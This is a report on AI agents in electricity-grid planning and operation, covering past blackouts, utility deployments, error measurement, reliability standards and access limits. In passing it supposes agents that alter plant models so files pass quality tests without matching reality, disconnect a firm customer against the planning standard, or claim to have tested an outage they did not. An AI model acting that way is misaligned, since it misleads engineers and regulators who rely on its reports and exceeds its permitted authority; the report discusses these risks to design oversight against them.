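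The report also describes errors unrelated to data. A technician, distracted while arranging help for a later step, wrote the time for step 6 of a switching order beside step 8. He then continued from step 9, which caused an electric arc and tripped the line. The relay settings on the transformers left operators almost no time to react. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's real-time software had correctly calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would push the other to about 139% of its normal rating, enough to trip it. The operator did not see the result because no alarm sounded and the display was not on screen.

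Even if he had seen the warning, he might not have acted. FERC and NERC found that IID had seen similar warnings on several days that summer and had planned to start extra generation only after the first transformer failed. That plan works when the overload is small, but on 8 September there wouldn't have been time.

### An agent preparing the 2011 studies (inference)

An agent told to "run tomorrow's study" would probably have used the summer case, because that was IID's standard practice and the file would have loaded and solved without errors. It would also have passed every check meant to stop an agent from inventing numbers. An agent at a neighbouring company would probably have repeated the 100 kV mistake. If its instructions restricted the study to equipment covered by the standards, it would have left out the transformers every time, whereas an engineer who knew the area might have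 questioned leaving them out.

Agents would have had an advantage in keeping the case up to date. According to FERC and NERC, IID could have learned about the Mexican outages from the California grid operator's website. Checking a few websites every evening and correcting a model of other companies' power plants is dull work, and a small utility may not have anyone to do it. An agent could do it every night, list each change with its source, and run the study with and without the changes. If the result changed from "stays connected" to "trips", an engineer would know which generators to ask about.

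An AI agent could use only the data it was allowed to see, no matter how fast it worked. When the report was nearly finished, fewer than 30 of about 100 western companies and agencies had signed an agreement to share operating data, partly because information about outages is commercially valuable.

An audible alarm would have alerted IID's operator to the warning he missed, and IID later arranged for its software supplier to add one. An agent could also have read the warning and phoned him, but it would have had more ways to fail.

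### Odessa: plants that cut their output when a distant fault occurs

The 2011 investigators found another modelling problem when they simulated the blackout. Their simulation matched the measurements well until San Diego separated from the grid to its north. After that, the standard western model predicted that automatic cuts in demand would save the isolated area, but the area collapsed within seconds. The simulation came much closer to the measurements after the investigators added what had actually happened, including the disconnection of about 1,000 MW of generation in San Diego and 589 MW in Baja California, all of which the standard model had kept running.

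Ten years later, a large amount of solar generation in Texas dropped out after an ordinary fault. On 9 May 2021, a short circuit occurred at a gas-fired generator's transformer. Protection worked as it should, clearing the fault in three cycles (a twentieth of a second) and disconnecting the generator, which was producing 192 MW, according to ERCOT (2022). But the Texas grid also lost over 1,100 MW of solar output, some of it from plants up to 200 miles from the fault, as described in NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*. NERC had already analysed several similar events in California.

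Another disturbance followed on 26 June 2021, and NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) covers both. A nearly identical event happened at the same place on 4 June 2022. This time the grid lost both solar plants and conventional generators, and NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes the loss as "unexpected and unplanned".

A solar plant connects to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that turn its direct current into alternating current. Their software and settings determine whether the plant rides through a voltage dip, briefly cuts its output or disconnects. Planners studying a fault normally have only a model of this behaviour, supplied by the plant's owner. If the models had shown every solar plant riding through the fault of May 2021, a study would have predicted a loss of 192 MW. The actual loss was about 1,300 MW.

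When a plant unexpectedly cuts its output during a fault, its model may have been wrong, or planners may have had an accurate model but never simulated that fault. Replaying the fault with the models planners had at the time can show which happened. If the simulated plant stays connected while recordings show the real one cutting its output, the model was wrong and needs new data. If the simulated plant also drops out, the model was good and planners need to study a longer list of faults.

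Investigators have long recommended this kind of comparison. In February 2004, NERC gave its regional councils one year to set criteria for checking models against measured grid performance. The Task Force strongly supported this because its investigators had found that models of generators and demand were often inaccurate. In particular, customers' equipment had drawn far more reactive power than the models assumed. Eight years later, FERC and NERC recommended checking the western models against data from the 2011 blackout. After the second Odessa event, NERC called for immediate industry action on inverter-based plants (*Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources*).

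### Agents and plant models (inference)

Replaying faults looks like one of the best uses for an agent. After each disturbance, it could collect the recordings, simulate the fault with each plant's model and list the plants whose measured output differed from the simulation. Staff probably do this only after large events, because they have to repeat the same steps for what may be dozens of plants. The recordings also come from outside the model, so an error in the plant's file can't be hidden from the check the way the old rating was in the two-line example.

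The agent should probably stop there and leave the correction to the plant's owner. If it changed the Texas models itself, it could produce files that pass every quality test but don't match the actual plants, as in the earlier repair experiment.

Correcting the models after May 2021 would have given planners almost 13 months' notice, before the event of June 2022, that a fault there could cause the loss of far more than one generator. They could have kept more power in reserve or asked the owners to change the inverter settings. The correction alone would not have prevented the event, because the plants would have behaved the same way.

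### How often to compare records

The strongest general argument for using agents in these cases is that they can compare records far more often than people can. Most of the information that operators lacked in 2003 and 2011 existed somewhere. PJM knew about the line outage that stopped MISO's estimator, and California's grid operator had published the Mexican outages.

Comparing sources more often also produces more false alarms. In 2003, the model that NERC used to track power transfers across the eastern grid had over 55,000 lines and transformers. If an agent checked the status of each one against a second source every five minutes and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 55 false alarms each time, or 660 an hour. Operators would soon ignore it. In 2011, the western coordinator's operators already had trouble deciding which of their many alarms to look at first. The agent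 could report each discrepancy only once, or report only those that would change the result of a contingency analysis, but any such filter might also hide an important discrepancy.

When an agent checks a study case against a second source, the second source may be out of date. Companies in the eastern grid used a shared system to tell each other about outages, and the Task Force found that some updated it only once a day. An agent comparing a correct study case with that system could have wrongly changed the case to show a tripped line as in service. It is safer to have the agent show both values with their timestamps and let a person decide, at least until the utility knows which source is usually right.

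### Why a lack of reported incidents proves little

Even if nobody can name a blackout caused by an AI agent, that would be weak evidence that agents are safe, and the older events show why.

Near misses rarely become public. FERC and NERC found at least two days in the summer of 2011 when the loss of one Coachella Valley transformer would have tripped the other before anyone could act. Neither transformer failed on the first day, and the public knows about it only because investigators reviewed IID's data after the second. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before August 2003. People have even less reason to publish a report when an agent's error does no harm or an engineer quietly corrects it.

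Harm has also had little time to appear. Utilities began trying out agents only recently, and a wrong study may do no harm until a particular line fails years later, as in the town example.

If an agent caused a disturbance by choosing a study case with an old rating, investigators might record only a data error. To find out that the agent had chosen the file, they would need its evidence log, and companies don't always keep the records that investigators want. The Task Force often could not get data on independently owned power plants because the local grid operator had not recorded whether they were running.

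Reported disturbances are also too rare to be a useful measure of agents' errors. In the earlier invented example, about 12 in every 1,000 studies were wrong when an engineer signed them. Suppose that one wrong study in 50 leads to a publicly reported disturbance within a few years. A thousand studies would then produce 0.24 reported disturbances on average, with a 78% chance of none. A utility would learn much more by counting the errors its reviewers find in agents' drafts.

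## What utilities and grid operators report from use

No utility appears to have published how many errors its reviewers find in agents' drafts. Utilities and their suppliers mostly report how much time agents save, with some description of which tasks agents do and who makes the decisions.

### The case for faster studies

Operators want agents because the queues to connect to the grid are long and growing. Requests to connect large loads in Texas reached about 410 GW in March 2026, according to T&D World, a trade magazine. That is more than double the 189 GW that Xie cited to ERCOT's committee in 2025. PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., recently reopened its queue for generators. POWER Magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that gas plants and batteries made up most of the capacity in the new applications.

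Amazon Web Services says that demand for studies is outpacing the supply of qualified engineers, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells agents for this work. But FERC's Order No. 2023, a federal rule, does put pressure on engineers by requiring transmission providers to study generators in groups and meet deadlines.

Delay can also make the grid less reliable. PJM has warned that it may be unable to meet demand later this decade, according to MONTCO Today's *PJM Turns to AI to Fast-Track Power Projects Amid Growing Demand* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that consumer and environmental advocates worry a capacity shortage could lead to rolling blackouts in extreme weather. A power plant can't help while it waits for its study, so a utility that rejects agents because they might make mistakes also takes a risk if it has no other way to get through the queue.

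Judging by PJM's figures, faster studies would probably solve only part of the problem. Since 2020 PJM has processed 294 GW of proposed generation, of which 103 GW reached a signed connection agreement. Of that 103 GW, only 23 GW has gone into service, 26 GW withdrew after signing, and 54 GW needs nothing more from PJM but has not been built. Developers told PJM that permits were their greatest obstacle.

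PJM used those figures to argue that its process was not holding up construction. But in November 2026 it asked FERC to approve a new process, partly to address what it called "insufficiently fast interconnection processes", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The new process would take 12 months, about half as long as the present one, and would replace three complete system impact studies with two rounds of screening and one study. PJM expects this change to save a lot of time whether or not agents do any of the work.

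Developers eventually withdrew about 74% of the capacity that PJM studied. A false-safe conclusion usually does no harm if the project is never built, but a false alarm might be the reason it isn't built. A developer who hears that the connection needs an expensive new line may drop out, and then nobody has much reason to check the study.

### Duke Energy and Amazon

The clearest account of a utility using agents for grid studies comes from Duke Energy. In September 2026, AWS announced Agentic Grid Planning, a programme it had developed with Duke's engineers. T&D World reports that the agents prepare data and run parts of the studies for connecting new generators. They work with the simulation software, grid models, scripts and engineering standards that the utility's teams already use. The simulator does the calculations, and engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. Duke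 and AWS are now extending the programme to large loads such as data centres.

The report doesn't name the simulator or the standards. It also doesn't explain how engineers check the agents' work or whether they see the source and date of each rating.

According to T&D World, AWS says the agents cut data preparation at Duke from about two weeks of manual work to hours. T&D World gives neither an error rate nor the number of studies the figure covers. "Hours" is also vague. Two weeks is about 80 working hours, so eight hours would be a tenfold improvement, while 40 would only halve the time.

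Saving two weeks of data preparation would do little directly to shorten the wait for a connection, because two weeks is less than 1% of the five years or more that a project typically spends in the process. The bigger benefit would be to free engineers' time. If a study takes an engineer six weeks, including two weeks of data preparation, and an agent cuts those two weeks to a day, the engineer can complete over 40% more studies.

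John Pressley, a managing director at Duke, says agents give engineers "more time for engineering judgment and review". That is true if Duke uses the saved time for review, but an engineer who uses it to complete 40% more studies has no more time to review each one. Duke's stated goals include increasing its planners' capacity, so it probably intends to do some of both.

The old 190 MVA rating in the two-line example also entered during data preparation. Engineers presumably spend some of the two weeks copying and reformatting, which software can do faster with no loss. But an engineer who handles the data for two weeks may also notice that a rating looks too high or that a plant has closed. The utility loses that informal check if the agent doesn't compare the data with current records. An agent that does make the comparison could be more thorough, since it can check every rating and an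 engineer probably looks only at the suspicious ones.

AWS's plans go further than Duke's reported use. *From Generative to Agentic* (Wang, 2026), an AWS slide presentation, assigns the steps of a connection study to five agents. One extracts and validates the application data, one builds scenarios, one runs simulations, one finds remedies for violations, and one writes the report. The presentation's diagram still includes application reviewers, engineers and lawyers. In an industry blog post, AWS describes using agents to automate the entire process, from the first application to the signed agreement.

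The agent that finds remedies would need the closest supervision. In the two-line example, the agent removed the overload by disconnecting a firm customer, which the planning standard did not allow. T&D World doesn't list finding remedies among the tasks Duke's agents perform.

Duke also has older automation that does not depend on agents. Distributech's *How Duke Energy automates capacity planning* (2025), a conference summary, describes capacity studies for local distribution networks in the Carolinas that use Duke's own power-flow algorithms. This automation also came out of Duke's work with AWS, so it is easy to confuse with the agent-based system. Engineers fixed its steps in advance, so its record would be weak evidence of how well a language model chooses steps.

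### PJM, Southern California Edison and ERCOT

PJM is using AI mainly for the paperwork that comes before a study. It will use HyperQ, a tool Google developed, to help review new applications. HyperQ came out of a partnership that PJM (2025) announced with Google and Tapestry, a grid project of Google's parent company, Alphabet. POWER Magazine reports that the tools will automatically take in applications and verify their data, and will combine separate databases of grid models into one platform.

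PJM's planners use different software for different parts of their work, from how equipment connects to the economics of a project, according to Tapestry's general manager in E&E News' *Google, PJM unveil AI plan to transform electric grid*. One shared platform could reduce the risk that two teams work from different versions of the same line. It could also spread a wrong rating to every team at once, leaving no discrepancy between their files to reveal the error.

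An AI tool that reviews applications may or may not be an agent. It could use a language model to read documents, or ordinary software to look for blank fields and impossible values. A mistake at this stage should be easier to correct than one in a finished study, because engineers still have to model the project. But a wrong value that looks plausible, such as a controller setting ten times too high, could pass into the study case.

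Southern California Edison has tried a different kind of AI, a learned approximation of the power flow. *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions*, a promotional article from the Los Angeles Times' business studio, describes the trial on one part of the utility's network. ThinkLabs, the supplier, trained its models on tens of thousands of power-flow scenarios. A trained model estimates voltages and loadings directly, without the simulator's repeated guesses and corrections. Separate AI agents then report violations and recommend remedies, such as batteries or flexible demand.

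The models processed a year of hourly data for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. The system also produced recommendations and an engineering report in under 90 seconds.

Engineers at the utility spend an average of six hours on each customer project, but the customer waits 30 to 35 days for the analysis. Most of that wait is time in a queue, which the article attributes to the number of requests and the engineers' other duties. The six hours also include preparing data and running the power flow, so they aren't directly comparable with the 90 seconds. But if the system saved even three hours per project, the queue could shrink considerably.

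A learned approximation can make errors that a conventional simulator does not. Suppose a line's true loading after an outage is 103%, and the learned model estimates 98%. If an agent reports 98%, software that checks the report against the model's output finds no error. Running a conventional power flow on the same study case would expose the mistake.

The article calls the analysis accurate but gives no error figure. An engineer could check it by using a conventional simulator to rerun every case with a predicted loading above, say, 90%, along with a random sample of the rest. The first set would catch any overload that the learned model had underestimated by less than ten percentage points, and the sample would help estimate how often larger errors occur. Sampling matters most for unusual network conditions, because a learned model tends to be less reliable on cases unlike its training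 data.

Less is known about ERCOT. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves*, an article on AI for connection planning, that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning. Xie presented a research road map to an ERCOT committee. Neither source establishes that ERCOT uses agents in its studies.

### A demonstration for the federal regulator

At FERC's software conference in July 2026, Gao and colleagues presented a research system at Argonne National Laboratory, which no utility was reported to be using. Its agent works with a unit-commitment program, which determines which power plants should run in each hour. The planner describes the study in ordinary language, and the agent gathers the data, builds the cases, runs the simulations, looks for risks and their causes, proposes solutions and writes the report. A person makes the final decision.

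In the demonstration, the agent summarised a case by calling the program's functions. The developers consider this more accurate than reading the raw data file. The agent then changed the case, started the solver and plotted the results. The user could also ask what might explain a result, and the model answered from what it had learned in training. Finally, the agent suggested remedies, simulated them in parallel and summarised the findings.

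The explanation is the weakest part of this sequence because it comes from the model, not the solver. Simulating the remedies is a good way to catch any that don't work. But if the model misidentifies the cause of a problem, it may never suggest the best remedy, and the simulations won't reveal the omission.

Gao and colleagues claim a "full audit trail", with every step logged, reproducible and audited. A complete log would let an engineer rerun the same code on the same data and get the same answer. However, the agent might make different choices if asked again, because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

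According to the slides, the agent also "writes down everything it did" for a person to review. A report written by the agent is weaker evidence than a record made by the software that runs its tools. If the outage command in the two-line example removed no line, the agent might still report that it had tested the outage, but the software's record would show the command and the unchanged network. The slides don't make clear how much the audit trail relies on each source.

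The presentation includes no accuracy test. Gao and colleagues list one as future work and write that "we still need a fair test of agent vs. expert".

### New York asks its utilities

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file inventories of their AI systems. This was a request for information and had no findings at its launch, though news coverage called it an audit. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities must report every six months and had 60 days, until mid-November, to file the first report.

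The order covers every use of AI in a utility's operations, together with the policies and procedures that govern it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include invented information, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which presumably means a system fails when conditions change.

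Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, replied that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early, none of which is a grid study. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and has controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. The commission noted that National Grid already uses a system called GridCARE to help free up connection capacity for large customers. That use is much closer to the work described here, but National Grid's reply did not discuss how often its systems make mistakes.

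The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That covers both demand-forecasting software and an agent that edits a study case. Officials told WXXI News that the review would look at the type of AI, such as machine learning or generative AI, which should help distinguish the two. The commission would need test results or reviewers' corrections, as well as an inventory, to learn how often an agent misses a violation.

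In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar inquiry into utilities' use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system and its level of human oversight. The attorney general's office says it knows that the state's utilities use AI, but that the extent of their use is not public.

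### Comparing the accounts

| | Duke Energy | PJM | Southern California Edison | ERCOT | Argonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prepare data, run parts of connection studies | Review applications | Estimate power flows, draft reports | Machine learning with MIT | Build and run planning scenarios |
| Stage | In use by engineers | Announced for new applications | Trial on one part of the network | Joint work, stage not reported | Research demonstration |
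| Data access | Duke's grid models, scripts and standards | Application data | Models of local networks | Not reported | Cases in the laboratory's own tool |
| Log | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Every step, according to the developers |
| Approver | Duke's engineers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | A human reviewer |
| Measured benefit | Data preparation cut from two weeks to hours, according to AWS | Not reported | Report in under 90 seconds | Not reported | Not reported |
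| Measured error | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The companies may have private error counts, but outsiders can't use the published accounts to estimate how often agents miss violations. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes PJM and Duke as "finding success" in streamlining parts of the process. A utility could be right about the time it saves and still not know how many mistakes its reviewers missed.

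The accounts are better evidence than the laboratory tests that the work is feasible. Duke's engineers apparently find the agents useful enough to keep using them with real grid models, which tests on standard networks could not show. The companies also say who makes the decisions, but their accounts don't show whether those people have the time and information to reject a bad study.

Measuring the error rate would take many studies. If a utility checks $n$ independent cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate $p$ is no higher than the value that solves

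$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than 1% of cases contain an error, the utility would have to check about 300 cases and find no errors. If redoing each case by hand took an engineer two weeks, checking all of them would take one person about 12 years.

A utility could do this more cheaply by having the agent prepare cases that engineers have already completed and investigating every difference. Some of the differences would be the engineers' mistakes, which the utility would also want to know about. This comparison would miss errors that the agent and the engineers both took from the same records, so the utility would also need to test the agent on copies of the old cases with deliberately outdated ratings.

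## Rules on access, logging and sign-off

A utility that lets an agent draft a study must still meet every rule that applied when engineers did all the work. In North America the binding rules are mostly NERC's reliability standards, which FERC approves and can enforce with fines. They apply to "registered entities", which FERC describes in a public notice as the users, owners and operators of the grid that perform specified reliability functions. A software supplier doesn't become one by selling an agent, so the utility is responsible if the agent omits a required outage from a study.

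The standards on grid studies and control rooms do not mention AI. FERC describes the cybersecurity standards as results-based and says they "do not specify a technology or method". A utility therefore needs no special permission to use an agent, but it has to work out for itself how to show an auditor that the agent's work complies. Several bodies have also published voluntary guidance on AI.

### Which version applies

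An agent that looks up a standard can easily find the wrong version. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, the official text of TPL-001-5.1, gives its effective date only as "See Implementation Plan", so a reader can't tell from the standard alone whether it is in force. NERC's website also has a 2017 draft of the previous version, with the same title and much of the same wording.

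The replacement dates below come from ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026), which lists standards that will take effect later.

| Subject | In force in the US, October 2026 | Listed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Planning studies | TPL-001-5.1 | None |
| Data for planning models | MOD-032-1 | MOD-032-2, 1 April 2028 |
| Comparing models with the real grid | MOD-033-3 | None |
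| Real-time assessment | TOP-001-6 and IRO-008-3 | None |
| Data that operators request from other companies | TOP-003-7 | TOP-003-8, 1 April 2029 |
| Quality of real-time data | TOP-010-1(i) | None |
| Operators' certificates | PER-003-2 | None |
| Changes to control-system software | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5, 1 July 2028 |
| Access to protected information | CIP-004-7 | CIP-004-8, 1 July 2028 |
| Protection of that information | CIP-011-3 | CIP-011-4.1, 1 July 2028 |

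TOP-003-7 took effect on 1 October 2026, so an agent with instructions written in September would already cite the wrong version.

The version of a standard that applies also depends on the jurisdiction. MOD-032-2 has applied in New Brunswick since 1 October 2026, according to the list published by the provincial regulator, NBEUB (*Reliability Standards*). That is 18 months before it applies in the United States. Ontario will phase it in over 2028 and 2029, according to IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026). Régie de l'énergie's *Reliability Standards Effective Future Date* gives 1 October 2029 as the start date for TPL-001-5.1 in Québec, more than six years after the US date.

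In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards, in a rule published on govinfo, so that utilities could adopt virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several virtual ones. The new versions become mandatory in July 2028, but ReliabilityFirst notes that a company may adopt them early. Until then, two neighbouring utilities could be under different versions.

A utility can avoid most of these mistakes by having its compliance staff keep a list of the legally binding version of each standard, and by giving the agent only those versions. The agent should not search the web for a standard, because search engines rank pages by relevance rather than by whether they are legally binding.

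### Planning studies and the data behind them

TPL-001-5.1 requires planners to assess their part of the grid every year and to document their assumptions and a summary of the results. Their models must represent existing equipment, known outages and planned changes. Since the two-line study concerns a new customer, FAC-002, the standard on connecting new facilities, probably applies too. It requires the study to cover its assumptions, the grid's resulting performance and the alternatives considered.

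Neither standard specifies who or what must run the simulator, so an agent may do it. A planner could meet the documentation requirement without recording the agent's individual tool calls. The planner must keep the models used for the current and previous assessments, which helps an engineer rerun a study later but doesn't show how the agent reached its conclusion.

Under MOD-032-1, planners decide what data they need, and equipment owners must supply it at least once every 13 months. If nothing has changed, the owner can confirm that in writing instead. If the owner in the two-line example cut the rating a month after its annual submission, the planning model could keep the old rating for another year without anyone violating MOD-032-1.

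Planners can use 170 MVA as soon as they learn of the survey, because the planning standard lets them supplement the owners' submissions with data from other sources. A planner who doubts a value can also send the owner a written query, and the owner normally has 90 days to correct or justify the value. An agent that checks the ratings could draft these queries for an engineer to send.

MOD-033-3 requires planning coordinators to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every two years. That is a long time for a plant model to stay wrong, as the repeated loss of solar power at Odessa showed. Those events also contributed to some of the newer rules. According to FERC (2026), its directives called for standards on modelling inverter-based plants, validating those models and including them in system-wide models.

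These standards don't require the report to show the source or date of each rating next to the result, which is an important gap for agents. A utility that wants reviewers to see that the 190 came from an old file has to make its own rule.

### Real-time operation

TOP-001-6 requires a transmission operator to ensure that someone performs a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses current data to check the grid's present condition and what would happen after further failures, taking account of outages and equipment ratings. IRO-008-3 puts the same duty on reliability coordinators. IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for NERC Reliability Standards and NPCC Criteria* shows that both standards have been in force in Ontario since April 2024. In 2003, MISO's software produced no valid contingency results for more than two and a half hours. That would now be a breach unless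 MISO had made the assessment some other way.

NERC's definition allows a third party to provide the assessment, so it doesn't exclude an agent. But an agent that only summarises an old assessment has not performed a new one. The operator's screen should therefore show both the time of the underlying calculation and the time of the agent's message.

TOP-010-1(i) requires an operator to have a procedure with criteria for judging the quality of its data and analysis, a way to show that quality to the people in the control room, and steps for dealing with problems. If an agent condenses 5,000 measurements into "no violations" and leaves out a "suspect" flag on one line's measurement, the operator loses the quality information that the standard is meant to provide.

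The same standard requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when their alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. An agent that reads alarms needs one too, since it could also stop working unnoticed.

Under PER-003-2, the people who staff real-time operating positions must hold a NERC certificate. An agent can't hold one, so it can't fill these positions. The standard doesn't address how much a certified operator may rely on an agent's advice. It also doesn't cover planning engineers, so they don't need a NERC certificate to sign the studies used to decide whether a line gets built.

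### Software changes and protected information

CIP-010-4 requires utilities to record the software on their more important control systems, authorise changes to it and check afterwards that the security controls still work. If a utility installed an agent on such a system, the agent's software would come under this process. But CIP-010-4 was written for operating systems and installed programs, and a supplier might replace the language model behind an online service without changing anything on the utility's own computers. The agent could then interpret a standard differently from one day to the next, with no entry in the change record.

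An agent that drafts planning studies probably runs on an office network, where CIP-010-4 generally doesn't apply. Smaller control systems are also exempt from most of these requirements. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* notes NERC's finding that low-impact systems make up a growing share of what the grid depends on. A utility that wants change control for its agent will usually have to set its own rules, such as rerunning a fixed set of solved studies whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

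Two other standards protect information that could help an attacker get into a control system. CIP-011-3 requires a utility to identify this information and handle it securely, and CIP-004-7 requires the utility to authorise, review and revoke access to it. According to a practitioner's post on Energy Central, a power-industry website, the information remains protected wherever the utility stores or uses it. Mejia (2026), in *CIP-011-3 R1*, reports that the regional body Texas RE is paying attention to this in its 2026 audits.

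Everything an agent sends to an outside language model leaves the utility's computers. These two standards very likely protect a network diagram of the control centre, which an engineer might upload just to ask a question about it. They probably don't protect a table of line ratings, though other rules may restrict it. Under CIP-004-7, an individual has access if they can both obtain and use the protected information. That fits the supplier's employees well enough, but it is unclear how it applies to a program acting under its own account.

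NERC is working on the broader problem of outside computing services. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a possible "100-series" of standards that would run in parallel with the existing ones and better suit cloud services. NERC is still exploring the idea. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) recommends giving the cloud project high priority. The roadmap's other main recommendations include stronger login checks, basic security practices and protection for data on public networks. The summary of those recommendations doesn't mention AI, but login checks and network protection would also limit an agent.

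### Guidance written for AI

NERC addressed AI directly in a November 2024 white paper on real-time operations. The paper treats AI as support for human operators, who remain responsible for decisions about the grid. This is consistent with the certification rule, but the white paper creates no duties.

The most detailed guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance's firmest position, on physical safety, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because they can invent plausible but false information.

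This doesn't rule out drafting agents. CISA places language models mainly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the control system, as an agent drafting a planning study could. It recommends that the control system push out a copy of the data, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. For example, an agent preparing tomorrow's outage study could work from a state-estimator file that the control centre exports every hour, without being able to log in there.

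The recommended human control depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, CISA suggests feeding them into the company's existing process for approving changes. If it acts on equipment, the agencies want limits and points at which a person must intervene, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They also want a way to return to manual operation or conventional automation when the AI fails.

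CISA advises owners to learn how often a system misses real problems and raises false alarms, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. The comparison is important in contingency analysis, where most outages are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 outages cause a violation, and an agent flags all 10 along with 2% of the harmless ones, about 20 of its 30 flags are false.

The guidance also advises owners to set purchase terms that require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the owner turn features off. A utility may need the right to turn features off if its simulator's supplier adds an agent in a routine update.

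CISA acknowledges that AI decisions can be hard to explain, which complicates audits. This is less of a problem for grid studies, because an engineer doesn't need to know why a language model removed line 1, as long as the record shows the removal and the simulator gives the same loading when the engineer repeats it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, The National Law Review reported that July.

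From then on, a high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life. The company that uses the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems. For a grid tool, it requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, and leaves the details to the developer.

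Six months would be far too short a time to keep the logs from a planning study. NERC's planning standard lets a planner reuse a study for five years, and in the town example the overload appeared two years after the study. A European utility that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs to examine when the line failed.

The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer who can comment on a report but can't block its release wouldn't have the necessary authority.

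An agent that only drafts planning studies is probably not a safety component. The Act's preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, such as water-pressure monitoring. A study tool does not directly protect any of these, because engineers must approve its result and then somebody must build or connect something. Planning a line for three years from now is also hard to describe as operating the electricity supply.

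An AI agent in grid-engineering software could still count as a safety component, because the Act's general definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, and a false-safe study can contribute to a blackout. But that reading could also make a spreadsheet with an AI function a safety component whenever an engineer used it to calculate a rating. Even a system that falls within the category can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and only performs, for example, a preparatory task. The developer must document why it thinks this exception applies.

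Whether an agent counts as a safety component depends on its authority. An agent that disconnects overloaded lines to protect them is very likely a safety component. One that advises a control room during an emergency is harder to classify. A utility that starts with a drafting tool and later connects it to live operations should therefore repeat the legal assessment, even if the software stays the same. A utility that built its own agent may have the developer's duties as well as the user's.

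### What an engineer's seal requires

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who sign and seal certain documents. An engineer who seals a document accepts responsibility for the work in it. The usual legal test is "responsible charge". Many states draw on a model law that defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who only reviews documents after others have prepared them is not in responsible charge. The engineer must take part while the work is developing and make or direct the engineering decisions. An engineer who receives a finished report from an agent, reads it and seals it would fail that test, even if the report were correct.

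For the two-line study, the engineer should at least choose the study case, outages and limits before the agent starts, and should decide how to read the load-loss table. The engineer should then check the calculation independently, which takes only a few minutes with two lines. In a large study, the engineer can't check every run by hand, but can recalculate a sample and examine the cases closest to their limits.

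The concept of responsible charge developed when engineers' assistants were human. An engineer who supervises a junior colleague learns over several years which mistakes that person makes. An agent may change with the next software update, so the engineer has to rely more on records and independent calculations than on familiarity with the agent.

This standard limits how much time an agent can save. If an engineer needs five hours to direct and check a study properly, they can seal about eight studies a week, even if the agent drafts 80. A utility that expects 80 needs more engineers or simpler studies.

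Many grid studies never receive an engineer's seal. Some states exempt utilities' employees, or engineers who work on their employer's own facilities, from the licensing requirement. In those cases the utility's internal procedure determines what the signature means. The utility could still adopt the responsible-charge test. Utilities often describe their studies as "reviewed by an engineer", and the test would at least settle whether that means the engineer directed the study or read the report.

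### Access limits for the two-line study

A utility could meet all of these rules and still give an agent far more access than it needs. For the two-line study, the agent needs a grid model, current ratings, the relevant standard, a simulator and somewhere to write its report. It doesn't need to change the official grid model, reach the control centre or send anything to the customer.

The utility first gives the agent its own account, which can read the official records but not change them. CISA recommends a separate identity for AI in the logs, so that its actions aren't mistaken for those of an employee or an ordinary program. If the agent finds a rating of 170 MVA in the owner's records and 190 MVA in the planning model, it can report the difference, but only the person responsible for the model can correct it.

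A program then copies the study case into a new folder. The agent works only on the copy, so a mistake there can't spread to other studies. Before each run, another program compares the copy with the original and lists every difference. The only differences should be an additional 20 MW of demand and, in each outage run, one line out of service. Any other difference stops the run until an engineer accepts it.

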